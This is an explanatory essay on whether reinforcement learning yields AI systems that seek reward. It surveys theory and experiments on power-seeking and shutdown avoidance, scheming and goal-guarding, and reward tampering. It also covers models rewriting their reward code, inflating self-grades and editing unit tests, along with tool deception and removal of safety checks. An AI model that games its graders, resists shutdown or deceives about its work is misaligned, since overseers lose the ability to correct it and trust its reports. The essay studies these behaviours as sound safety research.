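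These results are not the main support for Russell's critique, because they assume that the designer can state her preferences completely and address only whether a reward can represent them. Russell doubts that she can state them at all. A reward might express everything a family cares about in its kitchen even if no one in the family could write it down.

### Return is a utility function

The formula that Bowling and colleagues derive has the same form as the return, where the value of a sequence is the first reward plus the discounted value of the rest. An agent that maximizes expected return is therefore an expected-utility maximizer whose utility function is the return. Its preferences satisfy the axioms, so the argument from reward still uses expected utility theory.

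The two arguments differ in where the function comes from. A coherence theorist derives it from the agent's choices, and Shah objected that some function fits any choices. A designer who rewards a clean kitchen chooses the function before the robot acts. A twitching robot doesn't maximize that return, because another policy would earn more. The claim that a robot maximizes this particular function therefore rules out most behavior and could be found false.

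This answer to Shah depends on which reward the designer chooses, not on the mathematical form of reward. A reward of 1 for every twitch is also a Markov reward, and the twitching robot maximizes it. Bowling and colleagues suggest in a footnote that a system able to achieve everything we mean by goals might have to maximize cumulative reward, at least implicitly. If "implicitly" means that an observer could work out a suitable reward afterward, their suggestion faces the same objection as the coherence argument.

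But fixing the function in advance adds a premise that the coherence argument didn't need, namely that the trained system pursues that function. Bowling and colleagues consider the case in which a designer holds the preferences and a separate agent receives the reward. Their theorem gives the conditions under which some reward ranks policies as the designer does, but it doesn't show that the agent will learn that ranking. Abel and colleagues assume that the agent maximizes reward, and they set aside how reward affects its learning.

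### Most goals favor keeping options open

Bostrom and Omohundro argued informally that agents with almost any goal would avoid being switched off. Alexander Turner and others, including Shah, looked for a version they could prove. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) examines what most reward functions would lead optimal agents to do in environments with a finite number of states.

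Suppose a robot stands between two doors. The left door leads to a switch that shuts it down for good, and the right door leads to three rooms, any of which it can stay in forever. A reward function assigns the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 to shutdown and the three rooms, one value to each. The robot maximizes long-run average reward, so it goes to the place worth 4 and stays there. In 6 of the 24 ways to assign the values, shutdown gets the 4 and the robot goes left. In the other 18 it goes right. With a thousand rooms behind the right door, it would choose shutdown in only one of every 1,001 assignments.

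Turner and colleagues prove a general theorem of this kind. If one set of long-run outcomes contains a copy of another, at least as many ways of rearranging any reward function's values among states make the larger set optimal as the smaller one. No other state can be reached from a shutdown state, so agents that maximize average reward tend to avoid shutdown. In Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions make it optimal to stay alive, even though most are unrelated to the game's score.

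Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it by the average value an agent could obtain over many possible reward functions. If every place has a random reward between 0 and 1, an agent that can only be in one place expects 1/2, while one that can choose the better of two places expects 2/3. An action that leads to more power isn't always the one that most goals favor. Turner and colleagues construct an environment where one action leads to a power of 3/4 and another to 2/3, but the second is optimal for a random reward function with probability 2/3.

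The theorem supports Russell's view that the problem isn't specific to reward signals, since it doesn't involve an agent tampering with its reward. An agent with a fixed goal that depends on the state of the world often has reason to keep its options open, and shutdown removes them. The theorem avoids the gap in the coherence argument by assuming that the goal has this form. A designer who writes a reward for states of the world has already chosen such a goal.

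The theorem has three limits. First, it covers only optimal policies, and Turner and colleagues note that trained policies are rarely optimal in complicated environments. Second, the shutdown result applies to agents that care about their long-run average reward. A robot that cared only about its next step would have no general preference for the right-hand door. Third, the theorem counts all rearrangements of a reward function equally, but a designer doesn't pick one at random. She could give the 4 to the shutdown state whenever someone asks the robot to stop. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to choose good rewards, though they think it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking.

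They also conjecture that optimal agents that value the future highly will tend to gather resources at the expense of others. The theorem does not cover this, because they don't yet understand formally when power-seeking agents would disempower others. They say their results do not prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power.

### Objectives with guardrails

Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer who long led AI research at Meta, reaches almost the opposite conclusion from Russell about built-in objectives. In a Harvard lecture, LeCun (2024) called for systems that plan actions to fulfill an objective and are controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". In a Paris talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he gave language models as his example of systems that rely on fine-tuning for safety.

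LeCun's design includes a world model, which predicts the results of a series of actions. The machine uses these predictions to look for a plan that satisfies its objectives. Columbia Engineering's *Meta's Yann LeCun Asks How AIs Will Match and Exceed Human-Level Intelligence* reports his view that predicting outcomes makes reasoning and planning possible. In a statement reported by Crest Africa, he proposed hardwiring AI systems so that they can only act to complete objectives people give them, "subject to guardrails", such as not running people over. He compares these built-in objectives to the instincts of animals.

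LeCun's design fits Russell's standard model, since people supply the objectives and the machine pursues them. He and Russell disagree about whether people can write good enough guardrails. In an interview reposted by AIPressRoom, LeCun said that anyone who built such a system without guardrails would be extremely stupid, and compared it to a car with a 1,000-horsepower engine and no brakes. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports that he compares the risk to that of air travel and considers major harm extremely unlikely if engineers do their work properly.

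The comparison with aircraft works best for faults that engineers can find and fix. Aircraft became safer partly because investigators studied crashes and designers made changes, which the airplanes could not resist. Russell worries that a capable machine might resist. LeCun could add a guardrail that forbids interfering with an off switch, but engineers would have to define interference well enough to cover everything a more capable planner might think of. The robot that locked its owner out, for example, could also have used persuasion or hidden its plans.

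A guardrail's effect also depends on how it enters the planner's calculation. If it is a penalty added to the planner's other objectives, a large enough benefit can outweigh it. A planner that subtracts 100 for injuring someone will accept the injury for any gain above 100. A rule that no gain can justify any risk of injury violates the continuity axiom, so no utility function can express it. Such a rule would also forbid driving, because every journey carries some risk. *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* criticizes LeCun for leaving the guardrail terms unspecified and for not explaining how the component that adjusts them would learn to do so.

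One advantage of LeCun's approach over training a network on reward is that engineers would know what the system was optimizing. His planner would search for actions that satisfy an objective they had written, though they might have written the wrong one. By contrast, Russell describes trained deep-learning systems, including language models, as black boxes whose internal principles of operation are a mystery. But LeCun's planner would still depend on a world model learned from data, and it could choose a dangerous plan because the model failed to recognize a person in the road. LeCun said in the interview that nobody had yet demonstrated the design.

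## Does training on reward produce a system that wants reward?

LeCun's planner would pursue its objective because engineers would write it into the part of the program that chooses actions. A network trained by reinforcement learning has no objective written into it this way. The training algorithm uses the reward to adjust the network's weights, and the network itself may never receive the reward as input. Whether it ends up trying to get reward depends on how those adjustments change it.

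Alexander Turner, who worked on the theorem about keeping options open, thinks training on reward usually doesn't produce a system that wants reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he argues that a reward strengthens whatever computation led to it but does not give the network a goal. He says he believed the opposite when he wrote his doctoral thesis on reinforcement learning theory.

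### What a reward does to a network

Turner's argument concerns policy-gradient algorithms, the family that developers mostly use to train language models. In the simplest version, the network gives each action $a$ a score $\theta_a$ and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$\pi(a) = \frac{e^{\theta_a}}{\sum_b e^{\theta_b}}$$

The network picks an action at random with these probabilities. The algorithm then changes each score according to the reward $r$:

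$$\Delta\theta_b = \alpha\, r\, \frac{\partial \log \pi(a)}{\partial \theta_b}$$

Here $a$ is the action the network took, and $\alpha$ is the learning rate, which sets the step size. The derivative is $1-\pi(a)$ for the action taken and $-\pi(b)$ for every other action $b$.

Suppose a robot can either pick up a piece of trash or leave it. Both scores start at 0, so the odds are equal. The robot picks up the trash, and its trainer presses a button that sends a reward of 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, the score for picking up trash rises by 0.1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.05, and the score for leaving it falls by 0.05. The new probability of picking up trash is

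$$\frac{e^{0.05}}{e^{0.05}+e^{-0.05}} \approx 0.525.$$

A reward of 0 would have changed nothing, and a reward of −1 would have lowered the probability to about 47.5 percent.

The calculation uses only the action, its probability and the reward. The robot's probability of picking up trash again therefore rises to 52.5 percent whether it acted because it wanted a clean floor, because it wanted the trainer to press the button, or by chance.

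In a real network, the scores come out of many layers of weights, and the algorithm adjusts all of them, so what it strengthens depends on what the network was computing. If a trash detector set off a grabbing routine, the adjustment makes the detector more likely to set off the routine next time. Turner at first described this as reward reinforcing the computations that came before it. He later withdrew that wording because it isn't true in general, and now says that reward makes certain kinds of actions more likely in certain kinds of situations. He also says he isn't certain that changes to a network can be neatly described in terms of thoughts and motives.

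He then supposes that the robot finds out about the button and understands that pressing it would make the robot more likely to press it again. But training has strengthened only its habits concerning trash, so it has no obvious reason to want that. It even has a reason to avoid the button, since a robot that spent its days pressing it would leave the trash where it was. The guarding agent that Everitt and colleagues describe leaves its reward program alone for the same reason.

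Turner allows that reward can become a goal. Eating pizza strengthens the thoughts a person has at the time, which might be about friends or the shop around the corner. If they are thinking about how rewarding the pizza will be, they become a little more inclined to act for the sake of reward. Turner thinks the most direct way to become a reward optimizer is to already make some decisions for the sake of reward, and then have training extend the habit.

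### Three separate claims

In a later essay, *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, Turner separates three claims from the original.

One claim is that training a system on reward does not by definition make reward its goal. Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, suggested speaking of the algorithm's target and the policy's target, because "the agent's target" could mean either. In the example, the algorithm's target is high expected reward, while the policy's target may be clean floors or the button, or it may have no target. Turner compares this to evolution, which selected our ancestors for how many descendants they left. People don't generally try to have as many descendants as possible, so selecting for a quantity does not guarantee that the resulting creature pursues it. This claim is hard to dispute. Evan Hubinger replied that he and his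 co-authors had published the same point three years earlier, and that most serious alignment researchers understood it. Turner answered that he kept meeting researchers who agreed with it and then reasoned as if it were false.

Turner also argues that reward functions, as developers use them, do not represent goals. A utility function ranks outcomes by how good they are, whereas he sees a reward function as a schedule of adjustments to the system being trained. His main example is reward shaping, in which trainers add rewards for intermediate steps. A trainer might reward a robot for moving toward the trash, though nobody values that movement for its own sake. This is compatible with Bowling and colleagues' theorem, which concerns what a reward can encode, not what the algorithm does with it.

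Turner's remaining claim is a prediction that systems trained by reinforcement learning will not mainly optimize the reward signal. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. He concedes that most people would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure, unless they were very hungry. He expects trained agents to have some weaker desires of this kind, but not to put reward first.

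### Does reward-seeking score better?

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks training tends to favor reward-seeking. He argues that once a system understands the world well, a policy that chooses whatever it expects to earn reward will usually outperform one that tries to do the task. Suppose people rate a model's summaries for accuracy but also give slightly higher marks to a confident tone. A model that predicts what the raters will like will score slightly higher than one that tries only to be accurate, so training will favor the rater-pleasing model. Lukas Finnveden made the same point about human feedback in general, arguing that a model can almost always do slightly better by working out what will get the highest rating.

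Turner replies that training selects just as strongly for anything that coincides with reward. If a robot earns reward only by reaching a certain place, and that place is the only red object, then training selects equally for reaching red objects. Steve Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, adds that the order of events matters. In early training, finishing the task and earning reward may nearly always coincide, and the agent may come to want either or both. If it comes to want the task done, and later understands its own situation, it may avoid situations where finishing the task and earning reward differ, so training never corrects what it wants. Christiano considers this plausible only if the reward matches the task almost perfectly in practice. Byrnes answers that other pressures, such as a preference for simpler networks, could outweigh a small difference in reward.

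One commenter turned this into a story that Turner accepted as a fair account of his view. In it, training has made an agent honest, and the agent realizes that if it successfully tricked a person, the reward would make it more inclined to trick people. It therefore avoids such actions, and the inclination never develops. Daniel Filan doubted the story because complicated environments also reward trying new things in case they turn out well, and that habit would lead the agent toward subtle manipulation. Turner expects the habit to become more selective with experience, much as a curious person may explore mathematics but not crime.

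The mathematical results that guarantee a reward-maximizing policy don't settle this question, because they usually assume that the agent tries every action in every situation many times. If a drug on the other side of the world brought an enormous reward, an agent trained this way would eventually go there. But a real robot that tried everything would soon destroy itself, so developers don't train robots that way.

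Wei Dai offered a mechanism that does not require the network to try everything. A curious network that can see its reward as an input might consider trying to increase it and decide not to. Dai thought training would then push the network toward trying, because trying leads to more reward. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the 2022 essay, objected that a policy-gradient algorithm can only strengthen what the network has actually done, so it cannot strengthen a decision the network never makes. Matthew Gray replied that once the network did try harder for reward, it would probably keep doing so. The disagreement is about whether the idea of seeking reward ever occurs to the network during training.

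### The agent that ran past the coin

The coin experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite shows a trained system pursuing something other than its reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports the experiment, which used CoinRun, a game in which the player must collect a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. After the researchers moved the coin, the agents generally ran past it to the right-hand end of the level, still dodging the obstacles competently.

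They call this goal misgeneralization: in a new environment, an agent keeps its skills but pursues the wrong goal. To distinguish it from mere incompetence, they compare two ways of predicting a run of behavior $\tau$:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R) \qquad\text{and}\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

The sum on the left is based on the assumption that the system is pursuing some reward function $R$, and it averages over possible reward functions using prior weights $\eta$. The sum on the right is based on the assumption that the system is a device $d$, which follows a fixed rule without pursuing anything. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the agent earns little reward and the left-hand sum is larger on average. Under this definition, as under Fernandez's definition of goal-directedness, a goal must be the better explanation of what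 the system does, so a utility function that happens to fit is not enough. Langosco and colleagues could compute the sums only in a small grid world.

An agent can often get the coin without looking for it, so its success rate can be misleading. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of levels. A program that chose randomly among three ways of moving right got it in 55.50 percent, because the coin often lay on its path. The small difference may reflect only the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

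Langosco and colleagues found similar failures in other games:

- A mouse trained in mazes with cheese always in the upper right corner went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere.
- An agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and went to the gem 89 percent of the time.
- An agent earned reward for opening chests, each of which needed a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys. When there were twice as many keys as chests, it put off opening chests to collect keys it could never use.

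These rewards were all specified correctly, so training on a correct reward can leave a system with a different goal, and reward is not by definition the policy's target. The result is weaker support for Turner's prediction about advanced systems, because these agents were small networks that chose moves from pictures of a game. Nothing in the experiments gave them a way to represent a reward signal or prefer it to a coin.

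The remedy also gives Christiano some support. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2 percent of training levels, the agents got much better at pursuing it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah et al., 2022) found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20 percent of a level could find them anywhere in the level. When training separated the coin from the end of the level, the agents learned to pursue whichever one was rewarded. If training sometimes separates a finished task from a high score, the same pressure favors pursuing the score.

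But this pressure isn't always enough. The mouse kept heading for the corner even when the cheese was only somewhere near the corner, and stopped relying on location only when the cheese could be anywhere in quite a large area. Langosco and colleagues also cite a 2010 result by Singh and co-authors, who found that agents with limited experience or computing power often earn more of the true reward if trained on a stand-in for it. So a limited agent may earn more reward by pursuing a simple goal that nearly matches the reward than by pursuing the reward itself.

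### Policies that learn from reward as they go

Cohen is concerned with agents that must work out from their reward what counts as success. Defending that view against Turner's essay, he argued that the agents' deeper motive doesn't matter. A commenter had suggested that an agent might pursue high scores in video games because it liked games or had an odd obsession with points. Cohen answered that such an agent still works out where reward comes from and acts to get it, which is all his argument requires. Similarly, we don't need to know why Edward Snowden might want to enter the White House to predict that he would be arrested if he tried.

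This is a good reply to the objection that an agent doesn't ultimately value reward, but it leaves open whether training produces agents that act to get reward at all. The commenter's other example was a monk who realizes that narcotics would feel more rewarding than any meditation but declines them because he knows they would change what he wants. The monk models the source of his reward as well as Cohen's agent does, but he doesn't use that knowledge to get more reward.

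A standard example from research on learning algorithms shows how a policy-gradient algorithm can produce a policy of Cohen's kind. A network chooses between two levers, and the left one gives reward. If the network takes no input, training makes it choose left. If someone then swaps the levers, it keeps choosing left until further training slowly changes its choice. But if the same algorithm trains a network that can remember its past rewards, on levers that swap from time to time, that network learns to change levers after a run of failures. It does this even after its weights are fixed.

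Suppose the better lever gives a reward four times in five, the worse one once in five, and the levers swap about once in 500 tries. A failure on the lever that had been better is four times as likely if they have just swapped. Four failures in a row multiply the odds of a swap by 256, which is too little to overcome odds of about 500 to 1 against. Five multiply them by 1,024, so a network that had learned to weigh the evidence well would switch after the fifth. The network does something close to looking ahead and modeling the levers, and uses this to get more reward, although the algorithm that trained it did neither.

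The network with a memory uses reward as its only evidence of success, because nothing else in its environment distinguishes one lever from the other. In Cohen's terms, such a network would have reason to test the camera hypothesis if it understood cameras. A robot that already recognizes trash and wants it gone does not need to check its reward in this way, and learning that the reward came through a camera would not change its goal.

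Turner acknowledges that some systems optimize reward. AIXI does so by construction, and he wrote that it "will always kill you", but he doubts that any real system trained by reinforcement learning approaches it. In 2023 he added a note limiting his argument to policy-gradient methods that do not plan with a model of the world. Critics point out that many capable systems do plan. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, searches through continuations of a game and prefers moves that lead to wins. They argue that with enough search, it corrects errors in its network's evaluations and plays for the reward itself, giving up pieces if that makes winning more likely. Turner counters that most of its strength comes from the network's learned evaluations of positions, which may reflect features that were merely correlated with winning.

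The critics seem right that deeper search brings a program like AlphaZero closer to its written reward function. But AlphaZero applies that function to the positions it simulates. Everitt and colleagues' agents similarly score possible futures with their current reward function. AlphaZero's search would not favor changing the memory cell that records who won, because the change would not put its opponent in checkmate. So a planner can maximize a reward function without wanting to control its reward signal.

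Both sides also draw on human psychology. Turner notes that people learn partly from reward but mostly don't live for it. Cohen thinks this would be relevant only if people got all their goals from reinforcement, and he points to instincts such as sexual attraction, which people feel before any experience could reinforce it. A commenter replied that Turner and Pope's account of the brain already includes built-in reward circuits and learning by prediction. Christiano also finds the human case weak evidence, because fear of death and wanting one's children to succeed don't look like products of reward alone.

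### Seeking reward to protect another goal

A system may work hard for reward even if it wants something else. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) calls an AI a training-gamer if it understands how its developers train it and aims for reward on the episode, roughly the period over which training pushes it to do well. Some training-gamers might value reward for its own sake. Carlsmith is more worried about schemers, which seek reward in training to gain power for themselves or other AIs later.

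The most common story about schemers involves what he calls goal-guarding. Suppose the household robot has come to want as many flowers in the garden as possible, and its developers are training it to clean the kitchen. If it gardens instead, it gets no reward, and training weakens its interest in flowers. If it understands this, it cleans the kitchen perfectly until training ends, then starts planting flowers. During training, it behaves like a robot that wants reward or one that wants a clean kitchen.

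Carlsmith thinks schemers are plausible because so many goals would lead a system to scheme. Only a few goals, such as a clean kitchen or reward itself, make a robot clean the kitchen directly, but almost any long-term goal might make it clean the kitchen as a means to that goal. He also gives reasons for doubt. Training keeps adjusting the network after it starts scheming, so its goals may change anyway. A schemer's particular goal also no longer affects its behavior in training, so the goal may drift. And the system may never gain enough power to make scheming worthwhile.

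Schemers also need extra reasoning to connect their goal to their training and to check whether they could escape yet. In a rough calculation, Carlsmith imagines a network that can take 10,000 steps of reasoning in sequence and spends at least ten of them, or about 0.1 percent of its computation, deciding to play along. Scheming lets training settle on a simpler goal, but he estimates that this saves at most about 0.0001 percent of the network's parameters. He therefore guesses that the extra computation outweighs the saving in parameters, though he calls the calculation a toy and isn't sure it applies to real systems.

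The large number of possible schemer goals also doesn't establish that training is likely to produce a schemer. If there were $2^{100}$ schemer goals for every other goal, 100 training updates that each ruled out half of the remaining goals would be enough to offset that ratio. Carlsmith's overall estimate of the probability of scheming is about 25 percent for a model that is somewhat better than humans, has coherent goals, understands its situation, and has learned from human feedback on long, realistic tasks. This estimate is subjective and assumes that training has already produced goals.

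A system that guards its goals has a reason to control its reward even if Turner is right that it doesn't want reward. Pope remarked that an AI would probably want control of the button to stop people from using it to change its values, which he classed as power-seeking, not reward-seeking. The gardening robot and Cohen's agent might both lock people out of the computer that sends the reward, but the robot would then plant flowers, while Cohen's agent would keep securing the signal. Expecting this of the gardening robot doesn't require the argument about the camera, but it does require an explanation of how the robot acquired a lasting goal.

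### Why Turner raised his estimate

Turner has since withdrawn one of his arguments from 2022. He had reasoned that reward could become a system's main goal only if the system began to seek it early in training, before knowing what reward was. People, for example, come to value their friends long before they learn that the brain has a reward system. But a language model learns about reinforcement learning from text before its own reinforcement learning begins. It may therefore consider reward when it takes an action, and training can strengthen that consideration along with the others that led to the action.

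To illustrate the difference, suppose the trash robot's score for going after an object is the sum of two weights. One counts only if the object is trash, and the other counts only if the robot expects the object to bring reward. Both weights start at 0, and the score for leaving the object alone stays at 0. Training continues until the robot goes after trash 98 percent of the time, which takes a total score of 4. The robot then comes across the trainer's button, which isn't trash but would bring reward.

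| What the robot considers during training | Weight on trash | Weight on expected reward | Goes after trash | Goes after the button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only whether the object is trash | 4 | 0 | 98% | 50% |
| Also whether the object will bring reward | 2 | 2 | 98% | 88% |

A 50 percent chance means the robot has no inclination either way. The two robots behave identically in training, but the one that was considering reward now has a strong tendency to press the button. It still doesn't meet Turner's definition of a reward optimizer, because it would just as readily pick up trash that brought no reward. Real networks don't keep their motives in separate weights, and the outcome depends on how often a model considers reward while it works.

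Turner gives two other reasons for his higher estimate. Models have read many descriptions of clever AIs that always pursue reward, and a model that sees itself as a clever AI may behave the same way. He also now thinks it would be easy for someone to deliberately make a language model put reward first, perhaps just by telling it to. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports that versions of OpenAI's o3 sided with the grader more often as reinforcement learning went on.

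He still predicts that no system will turn into a reward optimizer spontaneously. He would concede if a published result showed a system trained by reinforcement learning that met three criteria:

- Given a clear choice between raising its reward signal without doing the task and doing the task without raising the signal, it chooses the signal more than 70 percent of the time across varied tasks.
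- The behavior comes from standard reinforcement learning, with no instruction to maximize reward and no training on examples of doing so.
- The system tries to influence the reward signal itself, for example by changing stored values or deceiving whatever assigns the reward, and does not merely find an unintended way to complete the task.

When all three are met, a separate prediction covers whether the behavior would still appear in a model trained without any text about AI, or whether other evidence would show that it came from reinforcement learning rather than imitation.

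The criterion about influencing the signal depends on a distinction that is hard to apply. One commenter described an AI that was asked to speed up a function and instead rewrote the timer to always report zero. Another would class the timer as an input to the reward function, like a camera, which makes rewriting it input tampering by Everitt and colleagues' definitions, although it could also pass for an unintended way of completing the task. Other commenters questioned whether the distinction matters much in practice. An AI that does whatever would make an untampered grader give a higher score may be nearly as troublesome, and after release there may be no reward signal to seize unless developers keep training the system while people use it. One of them still found it plausible that AIs would come to care about the literal signal, since many people would probably stimulate their own reward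 systems if they could do it reliably.

Turner ends the later essay by rejecting a view he attributes to Bengio, that reinforcement learning is "unsafe because it leads to reward maximizers by definition". Bengio and colleagues do hold that a trained agent keeps trying to maximize reward, and the coin experiment contradicts this as a general claim. But they describe that experiment themselves, and in 2023 Bengio presented reward tampering only as a possibility. Turner's point about definitions does not rule out reward tampering, and his revision makes it somewhat more likely, because a language model can have the idea before its reinforcement learning starts.

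## Do experiments show language models working for the grader?

Turner now accepts that a language model can begin reinforcement learning already having the idea of reward, and that training can strengthen that idea. Researchers can test whether this happens by changing one thing about a model and comparing it with an unchanged copy. They have rewarded models for cheating, let models set their own reward, and changed what models believe about the program that scores them.

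In the 2024 paper *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic rewarded a version of the company's model, Claude, for gaming tasks in fairly open ways, then tested whether it would also do so in subtler and more elaborate ways. In the final stage, the model could rewrite the code that computed its own reward. The gaming carried over to some extent, but by Turner's count the model altered the code in 8 of 33,000 trials, or roughly one in 4,000.

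This is good evidence against the idea that any model trained on reward will seize the reward as soon as it can. It is weaker evidence about longer training, because it shows how often the model tried the trick but not how fast the habit would grow if training kept rewarding it. A model could also choose every answer to get a high score without ever touching the code. Turner grants that this kind of reward optimization is hard to test for, since different motives can produce the same behavior. Even a model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" may be using "reward" as loose shorthand for doing well.

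### A model that writes its own grade

Tampering is much easier when the model's own output is the reward. Africa and Ting (2026) set up this situation in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* because developers increasingly use models' judgments of their own work in training.

They first prove a simple result. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, honest work earns at most $r$ per step, and manipulating the measurement always earns 1. An agent that manipulates forever gets a return of $1/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. An agent that works honestly for one step and then does the best it can gets at most $r + \gamma/(1-\gamma)$. The difference is

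$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \left(r + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right) = 1 - r.$$

If honest work earns 0.6, manipulation is better by at least 0.4, however little the agent cares about the future. Cohen's agent needed a long horizon because it had to give up some reward to test the camera hypothesis and then deal with people who might switch it off. In this proof, the agent can always manipulate without giving up any reward, and nobody intervenes.

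Africa and Ting then trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews as positive or negative, do single-digit arithmetic, and summarize news articles in one sentence. They compared three versions of the training.

| Version | Does the model grade its answer? | What sets the reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | An outside check of the answer |
| Honest | Yes | An outside check of the answer |
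| Self-grade | Yes | The model's own grade |

In the self-grade version of the summary task, Llama's reward rose to about 0.95 while the measured quality of its summaries was about 0.05. In the control version, reward and quality were both about 0.20. The gap was smaller for Mistral in arithmetic, where it inflated its grades but still got about 75 percent of the answers right.

When models graded their own summaries and the grade was the reward, their grades exceeded the quality of their work by about 0.92. The excess was still about 0.55 when the grade did not count, so more than half of it was ordinary overconfidence rather than an effect of the reward. On arithmetic and film reviews, where an answer is plainly right or wrong, models whose grades did not count hardly overrated themselves.

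Africa and Ting call this wireheading, but the experiment doesn't show that either model wanted reward, because a model could learn to write high numbers without representing them as its reward. It does help explain why Denison's model so rarely rewrote its reward code. Training can strengthen that behavior only after a model finds the code and decides to change it, whereas a model that grades itself will sometimes write a high grade from the first round on.

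The obvious remedy is to keep a model's grades of itself out of its reward, but Africa and Ting warn that a more capable model might still inflate its grades to influence whether its developers release it. Their two models were too small to test this.

### Does learning to cheat change anything else?

A model trained to produce one narrow kind of bad output, such as insecure code, may start to behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect called "emergent misalignment." In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied whether cheating during reinforcement learning has this effect. According to a summary by Højmark and colleagues, training on overt cheating increased misaligned behavior on prompts unlike those in training, because the models came to treat the grader's approval as separate from doing the task.

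Inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training to do the unwanted thing, partly prevents this. A model that has permission to cheat does not defy anyone by cheating, so it is less likely to learn that what the grader rewards matters more than what the developers want. If this explanation is right, the same action and reward can teach a model different lessons depending on how it interprets the action, which fits Turner's account of how reward works. However, Højmark and colleagues cite later work in which bad behavior still appeared after inoculation.

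*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), an OpenAI paper, reports a narrower effect. It compares two copies of a model from the o3-mini family, trained on the same programming tasks. One copy's grader did not detect when the model changed the unit tests, the small programs that check whether code works, and by the end of training this copy cheated about 80 percent of the time. The other copy had a stricter grader and almost never tried to cheat.

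Both copies scored 0 percent on the main test of misalignment. The researchers suspected that subtler problems might have spread, so they tried three more tests:

- In tool deception, a question requires a tool the model doesn't have, and the model may answer confidently anyway.
- In oversight sabotage, the model can improve its results by removing a safety check, for example while making a program more efficient.
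- In the third test, someone asks about events after the model's training data ends, and the model may invent an answer.

The copy that had learned to cheat did worse on the first two. Its rate of tool deception rose during training, while the other copy's fell. The researchers also trained GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, on 6,000 written examples of cheating on unit tests, and it became worse on all three.

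Cheating therefore spread to other ways of appearing to succeed and to removing safeguards that blocked a goal, but it did not make these models broadly malicious. In a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained to comply with harmful requests, examples of cheating increased misaligned answers, but only on subjects where the model already gave some. Even in the safety-trained GPT-4o, a feature of its internal activity that the researchers associate with a "toxic persona" became more active. They suggest that this increase could serve as an early warning.

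We can't tell from these results why the models deceive. A model that says it has used a missing tool may be working out what a grader would accept, or it may only have picked up a habit of presenting unfinished work as finished. To distinguish these explanations, researchers have to find out whether the model would behave differently if it thought the grader rewarded something else.

### Good intentions and good scores look alike

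Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research, define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and lets its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behavior. The grader can be a program that assigns reward in training, a scorer in a test, or a monitor that watches the model after release. A boat-racing program that drives in circles because it once earned points that way is not reward-seeking, since it has no notion of a scorer. Reward-seeking depends on the setting. A model might think about graders when it writes code, because much of its training involved writing code, but seldom in ordinary conversation.

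Usually a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one do the same thing. If a user wants a bug fixed and the grader rewards fixing it, both models fix the bug and get the same reward, so training can't favor one over the other.

The reasoning that some models write before answering shows their motives. Højmark and colleagues studied checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, which are copies saved at successive points in training. In one case a user asked for an odd number, but data attached to the request showed that a grader would reward an even one, and the model satisfied the grader instead of the user. In tests they designed to bring out such behavior, the early and late checkpoints reasoned explicitly about graders in 30 to 32 percent of attempts.

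A model can act on a belief about its grader without writing it down, and its reasoning may mention the grader even when the grader didn't affect what the model did. Højmark and colleagues therefore measure reward-seeking by changing what the model believes about its grader and seeing how much its behavior changes.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

The researchers change the model's belief about the grader by training it further on invented documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers, that describe a fictional world as if it were real. In one such world, OpenAI's automatic code grader gives higher scores to programs that use single quotation marks. The documents never show an AI acting on this, because the model might then imitate that AI.

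The preferences concern style, so neither choice makes the program better. The documents cover which type of quotation mark to use, whether to build a list in one line (a "comprehension") or with a loop, and whether to catch errors or let them stop the program.

An early version of the method, in which the documents gave only one party's preference, did not work because a model could infer another party's preference from it. Højmark and colleagues trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents about a fictional EU regulation that required comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership would want to obey the regulation, and wrote comprehensions. Similarly, a model that only wanted to help users might write comprehensions after learning that the grader likes them, because it guesses that users like them too.

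They solved this by giving the two parties opposite preferences. One copy of the model reads that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, while a second copy reads the reverse. Let $p$ be how often the first copy writes comprehensions and $q$ how often the second copy does. The gap is the difference between the logarithms of the two odds:

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} - \ln\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

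Suppose the first copy uses comprehensions 80 percent of the time and the second 30 percent. The difference is 50 percentage points, and the gap is $\ln 4 - \ln(0.3/0.7) \approx 2.2$. A model that sided with users would produce a negative gap, because each copy would write in the style the grader disliked. A model that ignored both would produce a gap of zero. The logarithm matters when a model already has a strong habit. A model that uses double quotes 95 percent of the time can increase its use by only five points, but on this scale that increase can still produce a large gap.

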